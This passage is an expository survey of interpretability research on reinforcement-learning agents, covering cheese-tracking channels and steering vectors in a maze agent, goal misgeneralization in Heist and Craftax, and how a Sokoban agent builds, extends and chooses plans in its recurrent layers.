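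The evidence for this effect is also the weakest of the three. Step distance and straight-line distance have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, some regressions did no better with the straight-line distance than without it. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 versions of the agent with different cheese areas. The two other distances had negative weights in all 13, but this straight-line distance had a weight of zero in three and a slightly positive weight in one. The evidence for step distance is stronger because the team tested it directly. When they lengthened the route to the cheese and kept the straight-line distances the same, the agent became far less likely to take that route.

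### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues next examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 activations, for a total of 32,768. One activation covers about one and a half maze squares in each direction.

Peli Grietzer, one of the team, looked through these channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values around the cheese and negative values elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They found 11 channels of this kind by eye. Setting channel 55 to zero made the agent slightly less inclined to seek cheese and had no other obvious effect.

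Activity that tracks the cheese might not affect the agent's behavior, just as probes have recovered verb tense from networks that had no use for it. Mini and colleagues therefore tested the channels by resampling, a form of activation patching. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in the 11 channels with values from another. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the agent should act as though the cheese were at that second location.

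In 200 mazes, resampling the channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the cheese locations matched. Even if the channels encoded the cheese's location perfectly, the 40% figure would be well below 100%, because the same first move is often right for two different cheese locations and the agent often ignores cheese that is far from the corner. The 11% figure would be zero if the channels encoded only the cheese's location, so they must also carry other information that affects the agent's moves.

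A control experiment points the same way. For 30 mazes, the team measured the average change in the action probabilities over all open squares, and repeated the measurement with 11 other channels chosen at random:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the cheese locations differed. But about 70% of their effect remained when the locations matched, which is more than Mini and colleagues expected. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's actions. An average over every square can also hide large changes at the few squares where the choice matters.

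### Moving the target with one activation

If the rest of the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, writing a false location into the channel should send the mouse to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, a value they chose by trial and error on one maze, and let the network compute the rest as usual. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

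To measure how well this works, they used a score for the direct path to each square. If the path has t steps, and the agent gives probability π(aᵢ | sᵢ) to the correct move aᵢ at step i, the score is

P = (π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t).

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path. If a path has four steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the chance of taking all four correctly is their product, 0.36, and the fourth root of this is 0.78. The product alone would give distant squares lower scores simply because longer paths have more steps. The geometric mean removes this effect, but a step that the agent almost never takes still lowers the score sharply. If the third probability were 0.01, the score would be 0.29, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.68.

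On mazes of 13 by 13 squares with no cheese in them, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647 over all target squares. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, raised the average to 0.695. This difference is larger than it looks. On a path of 20 steps, a score of 0.647 corresponds to about a 1 in 6,000 chance of making no wrong move, and a score of 0.695 to about 1 in 1,400. (The mouse can also make a wrong move, turn back and still arrive, which the score does not count.)

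Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the 11 channels can't be the only way the cheese affects the agent. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has other cheese-seeking circuits they did not find.

The edits also worked much better for some squares than for others. The score was about 0.9 for targets on the path from the start to the top-right corner, but fell below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from that path. Even there, the edits made the agent more likely to reach the target. One of the researchers guessed that in the largest mazes, the edits would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom right. This is partly a limit of the agent rather than the method, because real cheese in the bottom right often fails to attract the agent too.

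Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 influences the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Grietzer infers that the channels feed slightly different computations, each of which favours going to the cheese under different conditions.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also changed the agent's behaviour with steering vectors, which they calculated without training a probe. For the *cheese vector*, they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the mouse at the start, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

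v = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese).

They then subtracted v from the activations at every later step. In a toy network with two activations, which are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, v is (1, 1). If the activations at another square are (4, 2), subtracting v changes them to (3, 1).

At the starting square, subtracting the vector restores the activations for a maze without cheese. The subtraction is therefore a real test only at other squares, where the activations are different but the vector stays the same. Over 100 mazes, it made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of similar size instead made the agent's moves partly incoherent, so general disruption does not explain the effect.

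Adding the cheese vector had no effect. This makes sense if the vector affects whether the network detects cheese in a particular place. Subtracting it would hide the cheese, but adding it would only repeat a signal that was already present. Two other results fit this explanation. A vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, and subtracting the vector often has exactly the same effect as removing the cheese. In a few mazes the effects differ, so the vector does more than hide the cheese.

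Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, repeated the experiment on the other versions of the agent. It worked on nearly all the versions that ever go out of their way for cheese, but the results were ambiguous for the 2×2 version, which rarely does so.

Turner also made a *top-right vector*. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more attracted to the top right when it can reach a square close to that corner of the grid, so Turner opened a corridor to the corner, ran the network on the maze with and without the corridor, and took the difference. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, even in mazes where it normally stopped short. When Turner also subtracted the cheese vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, so the two edits did not interfere.

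Subtracting this vector does not make the mouse avoid the top-right corner. The vector often has little effect in small mazes, and at 20 times its normal strength it ruins the mouse's choices. A vector from one maze often works in another, but one from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. This may be because padding surrounds the small maze, so its top-right corner is near the middle of the full grid. If so, the vector represents a location in the image rather than a general tendency to go up and right. Turner could not explain why adding vectors works at all in a nonlinear network, or why each vector works only when added or only when subtracted.

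The same arithmetic later became a common way to steer language models.

### A belief about the cheese, or a desire for it

Turner, Grietzer and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter objected that it might simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. When the cheese moves, that belief should change, but the agent's desire for cheese need not. Similarly, moving a restaurant's pin on a map can send a hungry person to the wrong street without affecting their appetite.

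One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target area. The target moves with the cheese, if there is any. On this definition, the location signal is one component of the motivation, so changing the signal changes the motivation. The researcher added that any motivation must eventually reduce to steps that don't look like motivation on their own. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss channel 55 because it only records a location, and to keep looking for the motivation elsewhere in the network.

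The reader accepted that motives reduce to simpler operations, but argued that the distinction still matters for control. Changing the beliefs of an intelligent agent that makes complicated plans will not reliably produce a chosen kind of behaviour, because the effect depends on how the agent uses those beliefs in its plans, but changing its values might. The researcher agreed that changing beliefs was not a practical way to redirect the search of a very capable system, as others have proposed doing for alignment, and said the team was more interested in how training forms motives.

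On the evidence from this agent, channel 55 is better described as representing where the cheese is than as a motive to reach it. The successful edits either give the cheese a false location or hide it. None of them changes only how the agent responds to the location, for example by making the mouse avoid cheese it can still detect. Whether the mouse goes to the cheese also depends on distances that the edits do not control, so a false location far from the top-right corner often fails to attract the mouse for the same reason that real cheese there does. The top-right vector is a better candidate for a motive, and Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of the corner. But the vector comes from opening a corridor, so it too may only represent that a path is there.

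The term "goal representation" is still reasonable if it means a representation of the thing the agent heads for. It should not suggest that the researchers found a stored preference.

### Several targets in one network

Cheese is the only object in these mazes, so a channel that tracks cheese would look the same as one that tracks any target. In 2026, researchers studied a harder case, the game Heist, where the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to unlock the way to a gem. Langosco and colleagues had used a modified version of Heist to show goal misgeneralization. Their agent trained in mazes with few keys and many chests, where only opening chests earned a reward. In mazes with many keys, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

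A 2026 study used a network with five convolutional layers instead of 15. The researchers replayed the same walk down a corridor with a different object at the end each time. The same channels responded to every object, although the researchers had expected that each object might have its own. During the walk, a channel's average activation followed almost the same course for every object, but its level differed between objects. Sparse autoencoders also did not separate the objects into distinct features.

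The researchers then put the three keys and the gem in the four arms of a cross-shaped maze without locks. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one of the later convolutional layers, it took the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time. Shifting the activations by a single number changed which key the agent went for, but it could still find its way around the maze.

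Part of the explanation is that strongly negative activations mark the areas that the agent still has to visit. When it collects an object, the activations around that object rise towards zero. In one episode, one channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a positive constant therefore makes the activations resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. This does not explain why a negative constant favours the red key. In an earlier layer, a positive constant of 0.3 favoured the red key instead, so the researchers could not predict which number would select which object.

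A more local edit supports this explanation. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent went to the fourth arm every time. After they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the zeroed arms. The signal evidently marks places to go, regardless of which object is there.

Many of these edits used extreme values, which may trigger a response that the network never uses by itself. When the researchers redirected the agent by changing one channel at a single place, most of the values that worked were higher than 99.9% of the values the channel takes in normal play. Mini and colleagues' edit to channel 55 also used a large value, which they had selected because it worked. Their resampling experiment avoids this problem because every value it inserts comes from a real maze. Setting activations to zero is also better evidence, because zero is within the normal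 range.

Representations of goals were harder to find in a more open-ended game. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a transformer with about five million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Linear probes could predict which item the agent would gather or make next, but probes on the raw observation did about as well. Steering along the probes' directions did not change what the agent pursued, but transplanting weights from a copy retrained on a new reward, such as killing cows, did. Transplanting the 500 to 50,000 weights that had changed most was enough to make the original agent do as well on the new task as the retrained copy. The post interprets this as evidence that the agent has separate reflexes for particular goals rather than long-range reasoning that could be redirected to a chosen goal.

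### Goals left over from earlier training

None of these edits explains why the agent came to favour the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up analysis of the same agent, suggests that it may have first learned to go to the top right, which brought it near the cheese, and only later to go to the cheese itself. Training would then have stopped once the agent succeeded in the training mazes, before the earlier habit had disappeared.

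*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some support for this idea with newer maze agents. Brown and Young trained 108 convolutional agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape. Most then had a second stage of training with a different object as the goal. They tested each agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

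They gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B))).

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, for example, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences between objects they never had to choose between in training. They also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on the second, even if the second goal lacked those features.

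The preferences depended on more than the reward. Brown and Young's agents usually favoured shape over colour. By contrast, an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both studies measured only behaviour, so they show that a goal can persist after the training that produced it, but not how the network stores it.

### From a location to a move

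Channel 55 is in the middle of the network, so later layers have to turn a location into a move. To find this step, the follow-up analysis compared two mazes that differed by a single wall. The mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one maze and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer responded very differently to the two mazes. Its activations had a large sum when the route to the cheese led up, and channel 73's had a large sum when the route led right.

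These signals are reliable only in mazes like those in training. When channel 73 was highly active at a decision square in such mazes, the route to the cheese led right 98% of the time. When the cheese was outside the training area, its route led right only 33% of the time, and in the other cases the route to the corner led right. With the channel this active, the mouse went right 98% of the time in both kinds of maze, so the later layers evidently respond to the channel in the same way whether or not it indicates the route to the cheese.

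To check that channel 121 causes upward moves, the analysis set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful. The share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese rose from 40% to 52%. The post proposes that many such channels each make a particular move more likely, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the last layers add up these effects. This is a hypothesis about the whole network, based on a close study of only a few channels.

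These findings don't show that the network searches. It can add up influences on its next move without generating or comparing plans, and a marker for the cheese's location doesn't explain how it finds a route there. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The experiments don't rule out search either, because the agent has to work out which way to go around the walls, and nobody has traced how it does so.

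A reader of the original post suggested locating that computation by subtracting the cheese vector at different layers. Subtracting it from the input picture would erase the cheese, and subtracting it in later layers should have a similar effect while the network is still identifying what is in the picture. The layer where the subtraction stops working would then be where the agent has begun to plan its moves. This would narrow down where to look, but it wouldn't distinguish a network that compares several routes from one that computes a single direction, since either could produce this result.

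## Evidence that a Sokoban agent plans before it acts

Researchers know much more about how a Sokoban agent works out its moves than about how the mouse finds its way through a maze. In Sokoban, a careless move can make the level unsolvable.

The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by stepping into it. The push fails if there is a wall or another box on the far side. The player can't pull boxes, so some pushes can't be undone. To push a box away from a wall, the player would have to stand inside the wall, so a box against a wall can only slide along it, and a box in a corner can never move again. A push can also put a box on a target and still make the level unsolvable, for example by blocking the only corridor to another box.

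*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) trained agents on generated levels with four boxes and four targets. An agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. An agent that always pursues the nearest reward can therefore gain 1 point but miss the 10 for finishing. The team also released two harder sets, "medium" and "hard", of levels that earlier agents had failed ten times.

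### Three layers, run three times

The agent converts a picture of the board into a grid of activations with the same layout. Three recurrent layers, called convolutional LSTMs, then process the grid in turn. Each layer has its own memory and learned gates that control what it keeps, overwrites and passes on. Each layer's memory holds 32 numbers, called channels, for every square of the board.

The agent runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer on the next tick. The agent therefore has nine layers of computation per move, and its memory carries over between moves. A final module turns the last grid into a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward.

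Guez and colleagues trained the agent using only reward. Training made an action more likely when it led to more reward than the agent had estimated, and less likely when it led to less.

### The case from behaviour

Guez and colleagues judged whether an agent plans by its behavior. They argued that a definition based on explicit look-ahead would exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They held that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and make good use of extra time.

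Their agent solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 96% for a large feedforward network. When trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points lower for a version with one layer and one tick. The full agent, trained on levels with four boxes, did only 3.5% worse on levels with seven.

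To test whether extra time helps the agent, researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The picture stays the same during these *thinking steps*, so any benefit must come from further computation. The agent solved about 5% more of the medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues later trained the same design for two billion steps and measured a gain of 4.7% with six thinking steps. Their agent solved 6.9% of levels only with the thinking steps, but another 2.2% only without them.

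These results are consistent with planning but don't establish it. A recurrent network might need several steps to combine information from distant parts of the board, so extra steps might make its rules of thumb work better even if it never represented a future move.

### A map of future pushes

Bush and colleagues trained their own copy of the agent and guessed what a plan in it might look like. Since a push affects only neighbouring squares, they expected the agent to store its plan square by square. They tested for two facts about each square:

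- the direction in which the agent will move when it next steps onto the square, or "never" if it won't do so again
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't do so again

Both labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after an episode had ended. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the agent's memory at the same square, or from a 3×3 patch around it. The baseline probes received the same squares of the board itself. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate without finding any part of a plan. Averaging the F1 scores for the five labels avoids this problem. These are the averages at the best layer, where 1 is perfect:

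| Fact | Probe's input | From the agent's memory | From the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | one square | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next step onto the square | 3×3 patch | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push off the square | one square | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next push off the square | 3×3 patch | 0.95 | 0.52 |

A larger patch improves the baseline a lot, because it includes nearby walls and boxes, but it improves the probes on the agent's memory only a little. The agent must therefore store most of this information at the square it concerns.

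Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of its next actions in order. Probes for these actions had access to a whole layer and 64 times as many parameters, but did only modestly better than probes on the board. The plan is apparently more like a map covered in arrows, which shows where each box should go but not which box to push first. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe could predict the next box with an F1 score of 74.2 out of 100, but edits based on that probe changed the agent's choice only 5.5% of the time.

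### Plans that form and change

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over the first few ticks, both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once.

Some routes also changed before the agent acted on them. In one level, the first decoded plan pushed a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few ticks later, the plan used a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target, then correctly redirected one of them, since the other could not reach any other target.

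The researchers also altered levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows moved to a route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in only three of the five examples they show. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones. These examples come from levels designed to make plans easy to see, so they show what the agent can do but not how often.

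A larger test gives firmer evidence that plans improve with time. In 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps, which adds 15 ticks, and decoded its plan after each tick. The plans predicted what the agent later did increasingly well.

They also built levels in which the agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target at the entrance to a corridor. Doing so makes the level unsolvable, because it blocks the way to another box and target at the far end. The agent has to push the first box out of the way instead. It solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. In the decoded plans for the longest corridors, a path grew back from the far end, and the agent's first move changed when the path reached the entrance. General confusion in the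 first few steps would not explain why longer corridors require more time.

### Making the agent take the long way

To find out whether the agent acts on these arrows, Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short option. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares along the short route, and an arrow to the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they made the same edits with directions from untrained probes:

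| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, untrained probe | Box's route | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can sometimes divert the agent. That can't explain the results for box routes at the third layer, where the trained probes succeeded about 20 times as often as the untrained ones. Edits that added the arrow without marking the short route "never" were less successful, especially for the agent's path.

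Edits could also replace extra thinking time. Without extra thinking steps, the agent failed all 200 levels in a set similar to the corridor levels. Bush and colleagues added a single arrow at the corridor entrance, as if the path from the far end had already reached it, and the agent could then solve levels it had always failed. This is better evidence of planning than making the agent take a detour, because the edit supplies the missing part of a plan and the agent adjusts its earlier moves to fit.

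### When planning appears in training

If the agent uses these plans to benefit from extra time, the plans and the benefit should develop together. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it could solve with five thinking steps but not without them. Copies with more readable plans gained more from the extra time. The gain also appeared at about the same point in training as the ability to improve a plan while standing still.

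Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation is weak evidence by itself, but it does rule out the possibility that the agent benefited from thinking steps long before it had anything like a plan. In Taufeeque and colleagues' longer training run, most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After about 200 million, the benefit plateaued on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had become better at making time to think without being given extra steps.

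### Longer plans and harder levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the same two kinds of arrow on the hard levels, where greedy play fails. Their box probe gave the right direction for more than 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened, while the median solution to an ordinary training level takes 30 steps. The 90% figure covers only pushes that happened, so unlike the F1 score of 86.4 reported earlier, it does not count arrows the agent never followed as errors.

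Taufeeque and colleagues edited one arrow at a time during normal play. When they tried each of the three other directions for a box, the box went the new way 49.3% of the time. They noticed that the agent often resisted edits that would leave a box stuck against a wall, so they also reported a best-case figure of 82.5%, which counts a success if any of the three directions works. But three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would produce at least one success 87% of the time. The 82.5% figure therefore doesn't show that dead ends explain the failures, although the agent may well avoid dead ends.

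Taufeeque and colleagues' edits to the agent's own path mostly failed, partly because of the probe. The success rates above 90% in the table above come from a very different test. Bush and colleagues edited several squares in levels with two workable paths, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed one step in levels where most detours serve no purpose. When Taufeeque and colleagues used a simple level with two equally good paths, their edits did determine which one the agent took. They conclude that the route of the boxes comes first and the agent's path mainly serves it.

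Extra thinking time seems to help mainly by preventing greedy pushes. In levels that the agent solved only when given six thinking steps, without those steps it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which leaves the board unchanged but lowers its score, because every step carries a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such circles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They propose that the agent circles to give itself time to plan, which would explain why training did not remove the habit. The agent had no action for standing still, so circling was the only safe way to wait.

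On the hard levels, the decoded plan was worse at the start of a circle than at the same point in other episodes, with an F1 score of 51.1 against 68.1. It then improved by 0.96 points per step during the circle, compared with 0.60 in the other episodes. It also grew faster, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37.

A poor plan has more room for improvement, so the faster progress alone doesn't show that pacing has a purpose. Replacing the circles with waiting is a better test. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The researchers also stopped the agent just before each circle and made it wait for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed exactly the same path for at least 30 steps as it had after pacing. Pacing evidently helped mostly by giving the agent more time.

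Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new agents that could stand still, and varied the penalty for doing so. With a smaller penalty, the agents waited more and walked in circles less, while the total time spent waiting and circling stayed about the same. Some circles remained and may be accidents. A probe for whether the agent was pacing scored only 31.0, so there is little sign that the agent keeps track of its pacing. Training could have produced the habit simply by rewarding agents that delayed a risky push until their plans had settled.

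### Beyond the training grid

The recurrent layers apply the same weights at every square, so they can process a board of any size, but the final module accepts only boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this module with probes that read the agent's next action at every square, and combined the probes' outputs into one move. On medium levels of the usual size, this move matched the original module's 77.9% of the time.

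They then tried the modified agent on puzzles from public collections, without retraining the recurrent layers:

| Size of level | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Within 10×10 | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| More than 10 squares in one dimension | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| More than 10 squares in both dimensions | 64 of 484 (13%) |

Many of these puzzles are difficult regardless of size, and the agent failed most of those that fit its original grid. But it solved some with three to four times the area and number of boxes it had seen in training, including one that required 128 thinking steps. Rules for particular 10×10 layouts would be unlikely to work on puzzles this large.

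In a series of simple levels, the agent had to push boxes along a zigzag path. It solved every level up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16 or larger, however long it waited. In the larger levels, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the whole route.

### One plan at a time, perhaps

Bush and colleagues describe the process they observed as search, because the agent extends routes from both ends and replaces bad ones with better ones. Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly and report, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value.

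The researchers saw plans replace one another, but did not find several complete plans in the activations at once, or a mechanism that compared their values. A probe on a whole layer explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the agent's estimate of future reward. But the reward depends largely on how many steps remain, so the probe could be counting the squares on the agent's planned path. Probes at single squares did worse, and the researchers saw no sign that these probes' readings were the values of different plans.

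They also compared the agent with A\*, the search algorithm described earlier. If the agent worked in a similar way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A\* examines more positions. The relationship was weak, but the agent could still be searching with a different rule of thumb, and failing to find a close match is much weaker evidence than a successful edit. Taufeeque and colleagues later found weights that extend the routes and let stronger routes suppress weaker ones, so the agent may have a way to choose between partial plans.

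One rare failure shows how limited the agent's choice of targets can be. In a medium level with two boxes near the same target, the agent pushes one box onto it, removes it to make room for the other, and repeats this indefinitely. It never settles on a different target for either box.

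## How the Sokoban agent builds and chooses its plan

Probes can show where a route runs and when it changes, but not what lengthens it or why one route replaces another. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) examined the agent's weights to find out.

### One channel for each direction

For every channel and square, each layer keeps two numbers: a cell state c, which it stores, and a hidden state h, which it passes on. At each tick it computes

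c = f × c_old + i × j

h = o × tanh(c),

where f and j lie between 0 and 1, and i and o lie between −1 and 1. The layer works out these four gates from the picture of the board, the hidden state of the layer below and its own previous hidden state. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Because o can be negative, a layer can write a negative value at one square while the squares around it stay positive.

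The agent relies much less on the old cell state than on the hidden state. Replacing the old cell state with its average at the start of every step lowered the agent's success rate by 21%. Doing the same to the hidden state, or to i, j or o, left the agent unable to solve any level. The researchers therefore looked for the plan in the hidden state.

The researchers found the plan in what they call *path channels*, most of which stand for one direction of movement. A high value in a box-right channel at some square means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. In some channels the sign is reversed, and many of the grids are shifted by a square or two from the board. Of the 59 channels they assigned to the plan, 20 hold a single direction for boxes, 10 hold a single direction for the agent, and 29 mix several directions. The ablation described earlier showed that the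 agent depends far more on the memory of these 59 channels than on that of the other 37.

The researchers checked the labels by approximating each channel's activity with a weighted sum of facts about the current board and the agent's later moves. For the box channels, the correlation between this sum and the real activity averaged 0.66, but only 0.21 when the later moves were left out. The labels therefore capture much, but far from all, of what the channels hold.

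Edits give stronger evidence. Writing a new direction into the box channels changed the push as intended in 86.3% of cases. The closest earlier result is 82.5%, for probe-based edits where any new direction counted as a success, so the gain is modest for boxes, but it was much larger for the agent's own path.

The map of arrows also includes some information about order, because some path channels are active for pushes up to about 10 steps away and others for pushes about 10 to 50 steps away. If a box has to cross a square going right and later cross it again going down, the first push goes into a short-term right channel and the second into a long-term down channel. While the right arrow is active, it keeps the short-term down channel switched off at that square. Once the agent has pushed right, the right arrow disappears and the long-term down channel copies its arrow into the short-term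 down channel.

### Growing a route from both ends

A route starts from what is visible on the board. Blocks of weights called kernels connect the picture to the path channels and respond to boxes and targets a few squares away. In each channel, they activate the squares ahead of a box in that channel's direction and the squares leading up to a target from the opposite side. This produces several short route fragments that may not meet.

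Other kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call *plan extension kernels*, lengthen the fragments. Each covers a three-by-three patch of squares. If a square is active in a box-right channel, a forward kernel activates the square to its right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel activates the square to its left, where the box would have come from. The kernels extend routes forward from boxes and backward from targets, as Bush and colleagues had inferred from the decoded arrows of a separately trained agent.

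A third kind of kernel makes turns by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. Its weights are smaller than those for going straight, so a route normally continues in a line and turns only when it can't go further. Negative contributions at walls, at targets and next to boxes stop the route from extending too far. In one example, the kernels that extend a rightward route also add activity on the squares of the box and the target, and signals from the picture and from a target-detecting channel cancel this extra activity.

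Together these kernels form a transition model, a record of how actions change the world, which the agent learned without being given one in training. The model is very local. It encodes that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, but a kernel of this size can't represent the whole resulting position.

The network also has to remove pushes from its plan once it has made them. When a box moves, the new picture adds a signal of the opposite sign at the relevant squares, which deletes the arrow for that push and leaves the rest of the route in place.

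A convolution with a three-by-three kernel can carry information only one square in each direction. The agent has several channels for each direction, spread over its three layers, and these can extend a route one after another, so the route grows by several squares per move. On a 20-by-20 level, route fragments extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

### Erasing a dead end

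In the same 20-by-20 level, one route fails. A fragment grows backwards from the target to a junction, where it can continue upwards or turn left. The weights for going straight are larger, so the fragment continues upwards, hits a wall, turns, and then hits a second wall.

At the second wall, the o gate and the value of the box-right channel both become strongly negative. The extension kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones. This fragment grew backwards, so its dead end is where the box's path would have started, and the forward kernels carry the negative value from there towards the target. Once the negative value has weakened the upward branch enough, the other branch at the junction becomes active, grows, and joins the fragment coming from the box.

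Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative values near the second wall positive. The false route survived, and the network tried to join the two fragments through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for cases where an arrow lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as competition between directions.

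This test mixes two effects, because a neighbour with a strong positive value would strengthen the arrow through the ordinary extension kernels whether or not the negative value had weakened it. Setting the neighbour to zero would have separated the two effects.

Spreading negative values from dead ends is enough to solve simple mazes. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier experiment in which a recurrent convolutional network learned to paint the path between two points in 9-by-9 mazes. On a 33-by-33 maze, its output over 40 iterations suggested that it marks the dead ends as negative and the two endpoints as positive, then spreads both marks. A junction stays unfilled until all but one of its branches have filled in. It then becomes positive if any of those branches is positive, and negative otherwise. Unlike the Sokoban agent, this network never has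 to choose between two working paths, because the mazes have no loops and only one path joins the endpoints.

### Two equally good routes

The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so the strongest direction tends to eliminate the others. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. Long-term channels are not part of it, so the agent can store a later push without it interfering with the next one.

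To see how routes compete, the team built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but the down-first route was slightly stronger. Over the next two steps, it became dominant at the box's square and switched off the other route.

A small calculation shows how a slight lead can decide the matter. Suppose that each direction's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus half the other direction's. (These weights are invented and much simpler than the agent's.)

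| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The gap doubles every round, and "right" would fall below zero in the next one. Without the subtraction, both values would grow. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active and the network no longer settled on one. This is good evidence for the mechanism because removing those specific connections caused the specific failure expected from it.

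The agent then turns the box's route into its own moves. To push a box down, it must stand on the square above, so a kernel copies each box-down arrow one square up into an agent-down channel. Kernels similar to those for boxes extend the agent's path to the square where it must start pushing. Finally, a separate set of channels picks out the arrow at the agent's current position and spreads it over the whole grid, where the output module reads it as the next action.

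### Why long routes fade

The account also explains why the agent failed on very large levels however long it waited. Routes lose strength as they grow, and on a level of 40 by 40 squares they faded out after 10 to 15 squares. The agent was trained only on 10 by 10 boards, so training never required much longer routes.

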